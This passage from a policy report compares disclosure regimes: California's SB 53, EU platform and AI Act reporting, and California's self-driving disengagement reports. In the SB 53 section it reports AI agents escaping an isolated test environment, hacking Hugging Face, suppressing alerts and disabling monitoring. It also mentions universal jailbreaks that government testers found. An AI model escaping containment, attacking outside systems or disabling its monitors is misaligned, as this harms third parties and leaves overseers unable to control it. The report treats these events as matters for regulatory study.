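If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it failed to follow its own framework, which is a violation of SB 53. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may still have broken the law, depending on whether its system cards adequately summarised "the results" of its assessments. OpenAI could argue that a summary need not mention a tier, and the statute is vague enough to make that a reasonable defence. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation by late November 2026.

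The dispute also shows that, as a side effect, the mandate has produced more documents and left readers to work out which one a company actually follows. OpenAI now has one framework that guides its work and another that it wrote for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zhu, Anthropic moved commitments on security audits from the policy to the compliance framework without mentioning the move in its account of the revision. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes.

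### Why the attorney general sued under other laws

California has sued OpenAI over safety, but not for breaching SB 53 itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The second is that the testing created a public nuisance. The state wants a court order, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

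Bonta chose the Unfair Competition Law even though SB 53 allows a penalty 400 times as large. One likely reason is that SB 53 fits the facts badly, because its ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he does not have to show that anyone risked 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That law also treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

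The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

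There are no reports that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone, so it would have to fall under the fourth event, which involves a model deceiving its own developer. That might be arguable, but breaking into another company's servers is a different act. The developer may therefore have had no duty to report an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company.

OpenAI seems to accept that the law has a gap here. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. What happened at Hugging Face closely fits that description.

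A later disclosure fits the fourth event better. OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this met the definition, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the report would be confidential.

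Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from outside the SB 53 reports. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and its competitors often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions despite its investigation and subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

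OpenAI denies stonewalling the state and says it has briefed the office several times. It also points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack, and argues that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The lawsuit may eventually reveal more than the mandate has. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private. A lawsuit like this also follows a known disaster, whereas regular reporting is meant to inform people earlier.

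### Targets that companies set for themselves

SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their promises but sets almost no minimum for what they must promise. A company risks a penalty if it promises yearly outside testing and misses a year, but very little if it promises only to "consider" outside testing. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them. A cautious developer therefore has good reason to make its next framework vaguer.

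Large American airlines have worked under a similar arrangement since 1987, when the Department of Transportation began requiring them to report their punctuality. A flight counts as on time if it arrives less than 15 minutes after its scheduled arrival, but airlines set their own schedules. Suppose a flight always leaves on time and takes 110, 115, 118, 120, 122, 125, 130, 138, 142 and 160 minutes on ten different days. If the airline schedules 120 minutes, the flight is on time whenever it takes less than 135 minutes, which is 70% of the time. If the airline schedules 130 minutes instead, the limit becomes 145 and reported punctuality rises to 90%, even though the flights take just as long.

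*Do Airlines Pad Their Schedules?* (Forbes, Lederman and Yuan, 2019) found evidence that airlines had lengthened their schedules by more than changes in actual travel times would explain. Part of an apparent improvement in punctuality can therefore come from an easier target. Passengers benefit from a schedule that predicts their arrival more accurately, but a better punctuality figure does not prove that an airline is faster or better run.

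Safety frameworks can change in the same way. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research was originally "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", as quoted by Zhu. When it announced a later version, Google DeepMind said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In that version, the threshold became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Without the doubling example or the baseline years, it is much harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

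AI developers probably have more room than airlines to set targets they can easily meet. Padding a schedule costs an airline money because crews and planes spend longer on each trip, and the slower schedule may put off customers, whereas a vague safety promise costs a developer very little. Airlines also report actual departure and arrival times, which lets economists detect padding. A developer publishes its threshold and its own judgment of whether the model crossed it, but often not enough of the underlying results for an outsider to check that judgment.

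Targets set by the government have problems too. In a 2015 paper, Forbes, Lederman and Trevor Tombe found that some airlines concentrated on flights close to the government's 15-minute limit, where a small effort could turn a late flight into an on-time one. If California set a pass mark on a particular hacking test, developers could similarly concentrate on staying just below it.

The main argument for letting developers write their own rules is that nobody else knows enough to write good ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) argues that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise and should design their own risk management, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. (After finishing their work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic, another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser joined OpenAI.) The American Enterprise Institute's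 objection to prescriptive rules supports the same approach. Google DeepMind's threshold of a twofold speed-up in research illustrates the difficulty. The speed-up is hard to measure, and a legislature that had written the figure into law in 2025 might now be stuck with it.

This is a good reason to let developers change their promises, but not to let them do so without disclosure, since a company that has to list every change can still make as many as it likes. It also doesn't justify leaving out government checks, the other half of the Carnegie proposal. SB 53 provides fairly few. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the statute does not require any agency to check whether frameworks and system cards are accurate, and it requires no audit. The Carnegie proposal itself says that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure enough information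 about serious incidents reaches the government.

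## The European Union's platform reports and AI model reports

The European Union gives its regulator much more information about AI models than California does, but it lets developers keep most of that information from the public. Before the EU wrote these rules, Germany and then the EU itself had made social media companies publish reports on how they remove illegal posts. Those reports are public, so researchers have been able to find out how reliable they are.

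### Germany's complaint counts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report on these complaints every six months. According to *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019), lawmakers wanted the reports to inform the public and provide the facts for judging whether the law worked.

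The figures below cover the first two rounds and come from the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2019) and Raab's *Social networks publish their second transparency reports* (2019).

| Platform | Complaints, first half of 2018 | Removals | Complaints, second half of 2018 | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886 | 362 | 500 | 369 |
| YouTube | 215,000 | 58,000 | 250,957 | 54,644 |
| Twitter | 265,000 | 29,000 | 256,462 | 23,165 |

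In the first round, Twitter reported about 300 times as many complaints as Facebook, mainly because of where each network put its legal complaint form. Twitter and Google added the form to the existing reporting tool beside each post. Facebook (2018) put it in the Help Center, and users could use the tool beside each post only to report breaches of Facebook's own rules, the Community Standards. If 1,000 people on each network reported the same unlawful post, but only five of the Facebook users looked for the legal form, Twitter would report 1,000 complaints and Facebook five.

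Facebook's removal rate isn't comparable with Twitter's either, because people who search a help centre for a legal form are probably surer of their case than people who press a button. Facebook removed 21% of the posts that users complained about in the first round and 35% in the second, and it said that the quality of complaints had improved. Its reviewers checked each post against the Community Standards first and considered German law only if the post passed. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of removals how many posts were illegal.

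German media noticed Facebook's low count soon after the first reports came out. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million, out of a possible €50 million, for filing an incomplete report. The office found the form "too hidden" and said the report listed "only a fraction" of the complaints, according to CNN (2019). It also said that a network with several complaint channels must make them clear to users and count complaints from all of them. Facebook said it would appeal.

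Facebook's later figures support the regulator. Facebook's *NetzDG* (2019) reports 674 complaints for the first half of 2019. In the second half of 2020, the company began putting a link to the legal form next to each post. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) reports 77,671 complaints for the first half of that year, about 115 times as many. Illegal posts may have become more common in those two years, but hardly by that much.

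How a platform routed complaints could determine whether it had to report. Instagram did not have to publish a report because it received fewer than 100 complaints, according to the Library of Congress. A company whose complaint form was hard to find could therefore receive too few complaints to have to report.

The law required an "easily recognisable, directly accessible" complaint procedure, but neither the law nor its explanatory memorandum described what that procedure should look like. Heldt concludes that the reports did not provide a basis for revising the law, although this was one of their purposes. *Regulating transparency?* (Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues, 2020) compares the Facebook and Twitter forms and argues that regulators should treat the design of such forms as part of transparency. The German regulator did so, but slowly. According to a Bundestag document, by the end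 of May 2020 it had opened 32 proceedings over transparency reports and had imposed only one fine under the law, the one on Facebook, which was not yet final.

### The Digital Services Act before the template

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, since 2023. They must report on content moderation twice a year, assess the risks of their services every year and undergo a yearly independent audit. They must also publish the results of the assessments and audits. Whenever a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send a short record of the decision, called a statement of reasons, to a public database.

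At first the platforms chose the format of their twice-yearly reports. Nineteen platforms took part in the first round. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) notes that X, formerly Twitter, disclosed more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but no more than two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Italian, Latvian and Polish. These figures revealed a lot about X, but readers could not easily compare them with figures from a platform that counted its staff differently.

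Early studies also found contradictions between the reports and the database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) and *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared how platforms described the same moderation in both. X, Facebook and Instagram said in their reports that they used fully automated moderation extensively, but they did not record their decisions as fully automated in the database.

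The European Commission responded to such problems with a template that platforms must use for data from July 2025 onwards. It prescribes the categories, the terms and a machine-readable file format, so researchers can check the reports with a program instead of copying figures out of PDFs.

### What the template changed

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested the first reports to use the template. It compared the files of eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million statements of reasons that the same platforms sent to the database. The two sources should at least roughly agree because they describe the same decisions.

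The table shows decisions the platform made on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, and decisions it made after someone notified it of illegal content.

| Platform | Own initiative: database | Own initiative: report | After a notice: database | After a notice: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
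| YouTube (own-initiative figures exclude advertisements) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 |

Facebook's two figures are close, but Snapchat counted nearly 600 times as many notice-based decisions in the database as in its report. This may be because Snapchat treats ordinary user reports as legal notices in one system but not the other, which would repeat the German routing problem within a single company. Trujillo and colleagues stress that the data cannot show why the figures differ or which is right. They also could not detect decisions a platform left out of both sources.

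The template also requires platforms to report how well their automated moderation works. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that the system gets right, while recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches. For users' posts, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the system caught almost no rule-breaking posts, yet its accuracy was high because such posts are rare. If 1.1% of posts break the rules, a filter that removes nothing is right 98.9% of the time.

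YouTube probably calculated recall in an unusual way, since it reported 99.96% for advertisements. But a reader who looked only at accuracy would rank YouTube's system above TikTok's, which had 91.8% accuracy and 93.8% recall. Although the platforms filled in the same fields, their figures should not be compared.

Platforms had to break these results down by the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all of them. X covered seven, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Snapchat's reason was reasonable, since it does not generally record the language of a post. When a company has never collected a figure that the template requires, it has to leave the box empty or enter something else.

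YouTube entered a link to a PDF where the template asked for its number of users. The PDF listed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. The user figure is 1.65 times the total of Dutch residents, businesses and foreign tourists. Google, YouTube's owner, complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count users, but the figure exceeded even the limit that Google considered plausible.

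The law requires platforms to submit statements of reasons "without undue delay", but how quickly they did so also varied. LinkedIn usually submitted them on the same day, whereas X's median delay was 31 days and it submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year.

Trujillo and colleagues found that no platform's reporting was adequate in every respect. They conclude that the template standardised the structure of the reports without making platforms use terms in the same way. Nobody ran the same tests on the earlier reports, so the size of any improvement is unknown, but some old problems clearly remained. For example, Facebook and Instagram still reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

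Software could have caught many of the formatting errors, and the three researchers recommend that the Commission check each file automatically before publication. They also want precise definitions of terms such as "automated", and controlled exceptions for companies that cannot supply a figure in the required form. The definitions are the harder part, because software cannot detect when two companies mean different things by the same word.

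### What AI developers send to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

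The Act states these duties briefly, and the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A signatory writes a safety framework for the whole company and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The report describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail.

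The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples can show whether a model with a low hacking score tried and failed, refused to try, or lacked a tool it needed. The report also includes any available reports by outside evaluators.

The code is less precise about models that developers use internally. The report must describe the model's past and expected uses, including any part it plays in building or testing other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this doesn't specify what a developer has to disclose. They would ask how long internal models work without human direction, what share of the company's computing power they use, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under the present wording,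 developers could report these figures or only write a paragraph about coding assistance.

Developers must update the model report when something seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. If the cause is a change they are making to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, developers must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is as safe as a model they have already assessed. Leading developers often replace their best models within months, so some may rarely reach the six-month deadline.

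At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the code requires the developer to assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, and to record any departures and the reasons for them. California's yearly review does not require developers to record departures. The code does not require developers to publish the assessment.

Each update of the framework or a model report needs a changelog that describes how and why the document changed, which is more than the justification that California requires. Zhu measured how often developers leave changes to their frameworks unannounced, and points out that the changelog doesn't have to identify every changed commitment. This matters less to the AI Office, which receives the full framework and every new version within five business days and can compare the texts itself.

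The public gets much less, because developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as an earlier one. Developers initially make these judgments themselves, so how much they publish depends partly on their own view of the risk. The German reporting duty similarly depended on complaints that the platform routed.

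### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office may receive their information in a different form. That would make it harder for the office to compare Meta with Google, even confidentially.

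The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines, demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission would probably begin a case with a request for documents, which it does not have to announce. Outsiders may therefore hear nothing about its early enforcement unless it leads to a fine or a recall.

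### Confidential or public reports

The case for confidentiality is strongest for information that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which are single techniques that defeat a safeguard on a wide range of requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer could hardly publish such results before fixing the problems.

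Competition gives developers another reason to keep information private. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside experts. Unlike readers of a public report, regulators can also ask follow-up questions.

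However, the usefulness of a confidential report depends on the regulator that reads it. If the AI Office misunderstands a result, lacks the staff to check it or decides not to act, nobody else can find out. Confidentiality also removes the pressure that comes from public comparison and prevents customers from using the report to choose a safer model.

The platform reports give advocates of publication some good evidence. Journalists could see that Facebook's complaint count was implausible because Twitter's and YouTube's were public too. The Commission had the same platform reports and database as everyone else, but academics documented many of the contradictions between the two, and their criticism of the early reports helped bring about the template. If both sources had been confidential, no outsider would know that Snapchat's two counts of the same decisions differ by a factor of nearly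 600.

Publishing the figures did not correct them quickly, though. Facebook did not start putting the legal complaint link beside posts until two years after its first report, and a regulator fined it in the meantime. Public reports let outsiders find errors, but a regulator had to define the terms and threaten penalties.

The platform evidence also has limited relevance to the most sensitive AI results. A detailed biology evaluation might help a terrorist, unlike a count of the posts that YouTube deleted. Developers therefore have a reason to withhold the dangerous parts of an evaluation, but they could usually publish its basic facts at little risk, such as which tests they ran, whether the safeguards were on and whether an outsider took part.

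Confidential filing doesn't make the reports comparable either. The code requires rigorous evaluations but lets developers choose most of the tests, so the AI Office may receive complete reports from Google and OpenAI and still be unable to tell which company's model is more dangerous. Unlike the public, the AI Office can compare each developer's public summary with the full report and look for contradictions, as Trujillo and colleagues did with the platforms. That check would work only if the two documents used the same definitions, and most of the eight platforms failed to do this even with a compulsory template.

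## California's yearly reports on self-driving car tests

California has already required some AI developers to report a performance figure every year. From 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report how often the cars stopped driving themselves, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports. The DMV abolished the requirement in April 2026 because it had decided that other figures measured safety better.

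### What companies had to report

A disengagement occurs when a car leaves self-driving mode because its software gives up control or the test driver takes over. Under the California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to report a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safety required the driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, they had to report it if safety required someone to turn the technology off.

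Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January, normally covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, whether the car had a driver, who or what ended self-driving mode, and a plain-language description of the cause. It also had to state how many miles each car drove itself each month, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile.

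The reports left out a lot of testing and driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) lists these exclusions: testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, and testing of driver-assistance systems, which need constant human supervision. Companies also did not have to report disengagements by cars they had deployed as a commercial service after testing.

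The exemption for deployed fleets became more important as the industry grew. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies' yearly reports for the three years to November 2025 covered only about 22 million miles, the sum of the totals in The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* and the DMV's 2026 announcement. A 2024 bill, California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to deployed cars, but the exemption remained.

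### How the same driving can produce different rates

The rule let each company judge whether safety had required a takeover. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles and each have 200 takeovers. One company reports all 200, which is 2 per 1,000 miles. The other reviews its recordings, decides that only 20 were relevant to safety, and reports 0.2 per 1,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better, although its cars drove no better. Scoring rules can affect AI test results in a similar way.

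A company could make this decision by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV proposed that companies report takeovers "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likelihood of crashes". This suggests that some companies had been leaving out takeovers they judged unnecessary based on simulations.

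The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes says that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the text of the reporting rule was clearly narrower. Companies probably interpreted the rule in different ways too, since even the regulator misdescribed it after 12 years.

A company with better cars can look worse if it tests on harder roads. Suppose company A's cars disengage once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles on city streets. Company B's cars disengage half as often, once every 20,000 miles on freeways and once every 2,000 miles on city streets. If A drives 90,000 miles on freeways and 10,000 in the city, it can expect 19 disengagements. If B does the reverse, it can expect about 45.

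The California filings did not contain enough information to correct for differences of this kind, as hospital ratings try to do. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) mentions the missing road types as one reason not to base a safety requirement on these rates, even though such a requirement looks feasible at first.

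The purpose of a test also affects the disengagement rate. A company that sends its cars to look for roadworks and heavy rain will have more disengagements than one that repeats a familiar route, and it may also learn more. A company can lower its rate just by adding easy miles. If it has 20 disengagements in 100,000 miles and then drives another 100,000 on quiet roads with only one more, its rate falls from 0.2 to 0.105 per 1,000 miles.

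The most worrying incentive is for companies to tell their test drivers to wait before taking over from the car, because a late takeover could kill someone. Taking over early makes the test safer but may raise the company's reported rate of takeovers. The reports could not show whether any company told its drivers to wait, because a takeover that never happened leaves no record.

### What the filings contained

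The reported rates varied enormously. The 2016 figures below come from *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The later figures come from *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021).

| Company | Period | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
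|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 2016 | 3,125 | 178 | 57 |
| Waymo | 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 0.20 |
| Waymo | December 2017 to November 2019 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | December 2017 to November 2019 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | December 2017 to November 2019 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | December 2017 to November 2019 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 |

Delphi's disengagement rate in 2016 was nearly 300 times Waymo's. Waymo's cars may well have been much better, but Delphi drove little more than the distance across the United States in total, and its rate could depend heavily on where it tested and what it was trying out. Consumer Watchdog treated the disengagements as failures of the technology, but the form also let companies attribute them to weather, construction or emergencies.

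The gap between Waymo and Cruise is more interesting because both companies drove more than a million miles. Cruise's rate was 46% higher. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if disengagements occur independently, but a modest difference in how the companies counted them could. Waymo's rate would have equalled Cruise's if Waymo had reported about 100 more disengagements over two years and 2.7 million miles. The filings do not show whether the companies counted differently, so a reader can't tell whose cars were more reliable.

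Comparing a company with its own past is safer, since it may have kept the same counting method and tested in similar places. Waymo's rate more than halved between 2016 and the later period, which probably reflects some real progress. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that a company may change the threshold at which its software gives up control. It also notes that the technology can change within a year, so a yearly rate may average several versions of the software.

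### What researchers did with the data

Researchers mostly used the reports to find out why cars disengaged and whether they did so less often over time. Hong and colleagues review several of these studies. Lv and colleagues (2018) examined the reports from 2014 and 2015 and concluded that software problems and limitations were the most common causes of disengagement. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) used data up to 2017 to study causes and relate a company's disengagement rate to the total distance it had driven.

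Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether the cars were becoming more reliable. Their model is

expected disengagements of a car on a given day = λ₀(*t*) × *x*(*t*)

where *x*(*t*) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(*t*) is the underlying rate per thousand miles at that time. A car that drives twice as far should disengage twice as often, so the model corrects for distance. If λ₀ falls over the two years, the model treats the cars as having become more reliable. Companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers had to assume that each car drove the same distance every day of the month.

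The model does not correct for road type or for how each company defines a disengagement. If a company stopped reporting half of its disengagements, λ₀ would halve and its cars would seem twice as reliable. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the filings contain no information about unreported events.

The causes were also hard to compare, because companies described them in their own words. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a program to group the descriptions from the 2023 reports by similarity, then labelled each group by hand. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) also used language-processing software, on the reports from 2014 to 2020. Such methods can sort thousands of descriptions, but one company may blame traffic for a problem that another would call a "planning error". Nobody could trace a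 failure to its underlying cause from the reports alone, because that would take the car's own logs.

### Criticism and defence

Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the consultancy Navigant, called the reports "effectively meaningless" in The Verge (2020). He objected that companies had a lot of discretion over when to disengage and tested in different environments. He wanted every company to pass a standard performance test before it could use public roads.

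In their comments to the DMV, manufacturers argued that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, so disengagements have little to do with safety. This is a reasonable criticism of counting all takeovers, but it is less convincing against the old rule, which required manufacturers to report only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. Manufacturers also had an obvious interest in getting rid of a figure that made them look bad.

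The best defence of the reports is that the public had little other information about self-driving tests. A 2019 article in The Verge warned that the figures could mislead but called them the public's best glimpse of the testing. Hong and colleagues chose to study cars partly because California's reports made public the kind of reliability data that companies usually keep secret. Most big developers also sent voluntary safety reports to the federal government, but these contained little hard data. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes them as mostly high-level narratives. Companies also had to report collisions, but those reports left out tests that went badly without one.

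The mileage figures were useful even to people who distrusted the disengagement counts. For example, they let the California DMV tell the public that 20 companies with testing permits had done no testing on public roads in the year to November 2024. Investors therefore could not take a permit as proof that a company had cars on the road.

The DMV used the reports to start discussions with manufacturers about problems their cars had encountered. It said in its 2026 announcement that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But it published counts and mileage for every company, and journalists and campaigners used them to compare companies.

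### Did the reports improve?

The reports became more detailed and easier to use. Until December 2017, companies gave only monthly totals of disengagements, but from then on they gave the exact date of each one. Hong and colleagues had to convert the 2017–18 reports from PDFs by hand, but the DMV provided the next year's data in a spreadsheet format. In January 2025, every company filed by the deadline.

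Consistency improved much less. In 2025, 11 years after creating the requirement, the DMV was still proposing to introduce "consistent categories". More detail about reported events does not help readers find the events that companies decided not to report.

The disengagement measure became less suitable as the technology advanced. The DMV designed it for cars with a human ready to take over, but in the year to November 2023 more than a third of test miles were driverless. A driverless car can get stuck and block a road without its self-driving system disengaging. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and news reports.

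### The measures that replaced disengagements

In April 2025 the DMV planned to keep disengagement reports and improve them. Companies would have filed monthly, used fixed categories, and reported every takeover that a test driver considered appropriate. They would have left out only expected takeovers, such as those in a planned test or when a car reached the edge of its approved area. In the example above, both companies would have reported 200 takeovers.

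Manufacturers collectively opposed this expansion, and the DMV gave way. The rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The table is based on the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) and the Assembly's paper.

| Measure | What counts | Test cars | Deployed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | Monthly, if they have a test driver | Quarterly, if they need a person ready to take over |
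| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, if driverless |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
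| Collisions | Crashes that federal rules require companies to report | Within five days, with updates and monthly reports | Within five days, with updates and monthly reports |

The first monthly reports were due on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly ones on 30 September. The California DMV argues that the new measures focus on real failures instead of routine decisions and cautious driving. Companies must fill in a template, which comes with a dictionary that defines each entry and its unit of measurement. The monthly reports also reach the agency early enough for it to raise problems with the company.

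These are improvements, especially the inclusion of deployed fleets, but the system-failure measure brings back some of the old discretion. Suppose the software misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver brakes. One company might report a failure because the car was not driving reliably, while another might say that nothing malfunctioned. The California State Assembly notes that the definition includes "degraded" performance, which is too vague to settle the question. If the companies in the worked example now report only failures, they would have to agree on which takeovers were failures for both to report 20.

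The definition of an immobilisation also leaves out some serious disruption. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. If the car drives away by itself after a remote assistant gives it advice, the company does not have to report the stop, however long it lasted.

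Hard braking leaves the least room for judgment because the car's instruments can measure it, but the DMV narrowed this measure after companies commented on it. The original proposal covered all public roads, while the final rule excludes those with speed limits below 35 mph, which include many city streets. The DMV reasoned that sudden braking is more likely to cause a crash on faster roads and is sometimes a good response to danger. It also dropped a requirement to explain each braking event in the reports companies file when they apply to change a driverless testing permit, because this would have taken too much manual work.

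Besides these figures, the DMV requires a company that wants to test without a driver to describe its safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, and the evidence behind it. The agency can ask outside experts to review the argument and can demand more information about particular incidents. It can therefore investigate an unusual monthly figure, which is a better use of the data than ranking companies.

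A single yearly figure for AI developers would have the same problems as the disengagement rate. If California required developers to report how many times a year they lost control of their agents during testing, a company that monitored its agents closely would probably find more cases than a careless rival. Another company could report fewer by counting only agents that reached an outside network. Dividing the count by the hours the agents worked would adjust for the amount of testing but not for its difficulty. A yearly average would also combine several models with different safeguards.

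A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report every event that meets a broad, observable definition and label its severity. If both companies in the worked example had reported 200 takeovers and marked the ones they considered relevant to safety, readers could have calculated either rate and questioned the labels.

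## Clinical trials and the legal duty to report results within a year

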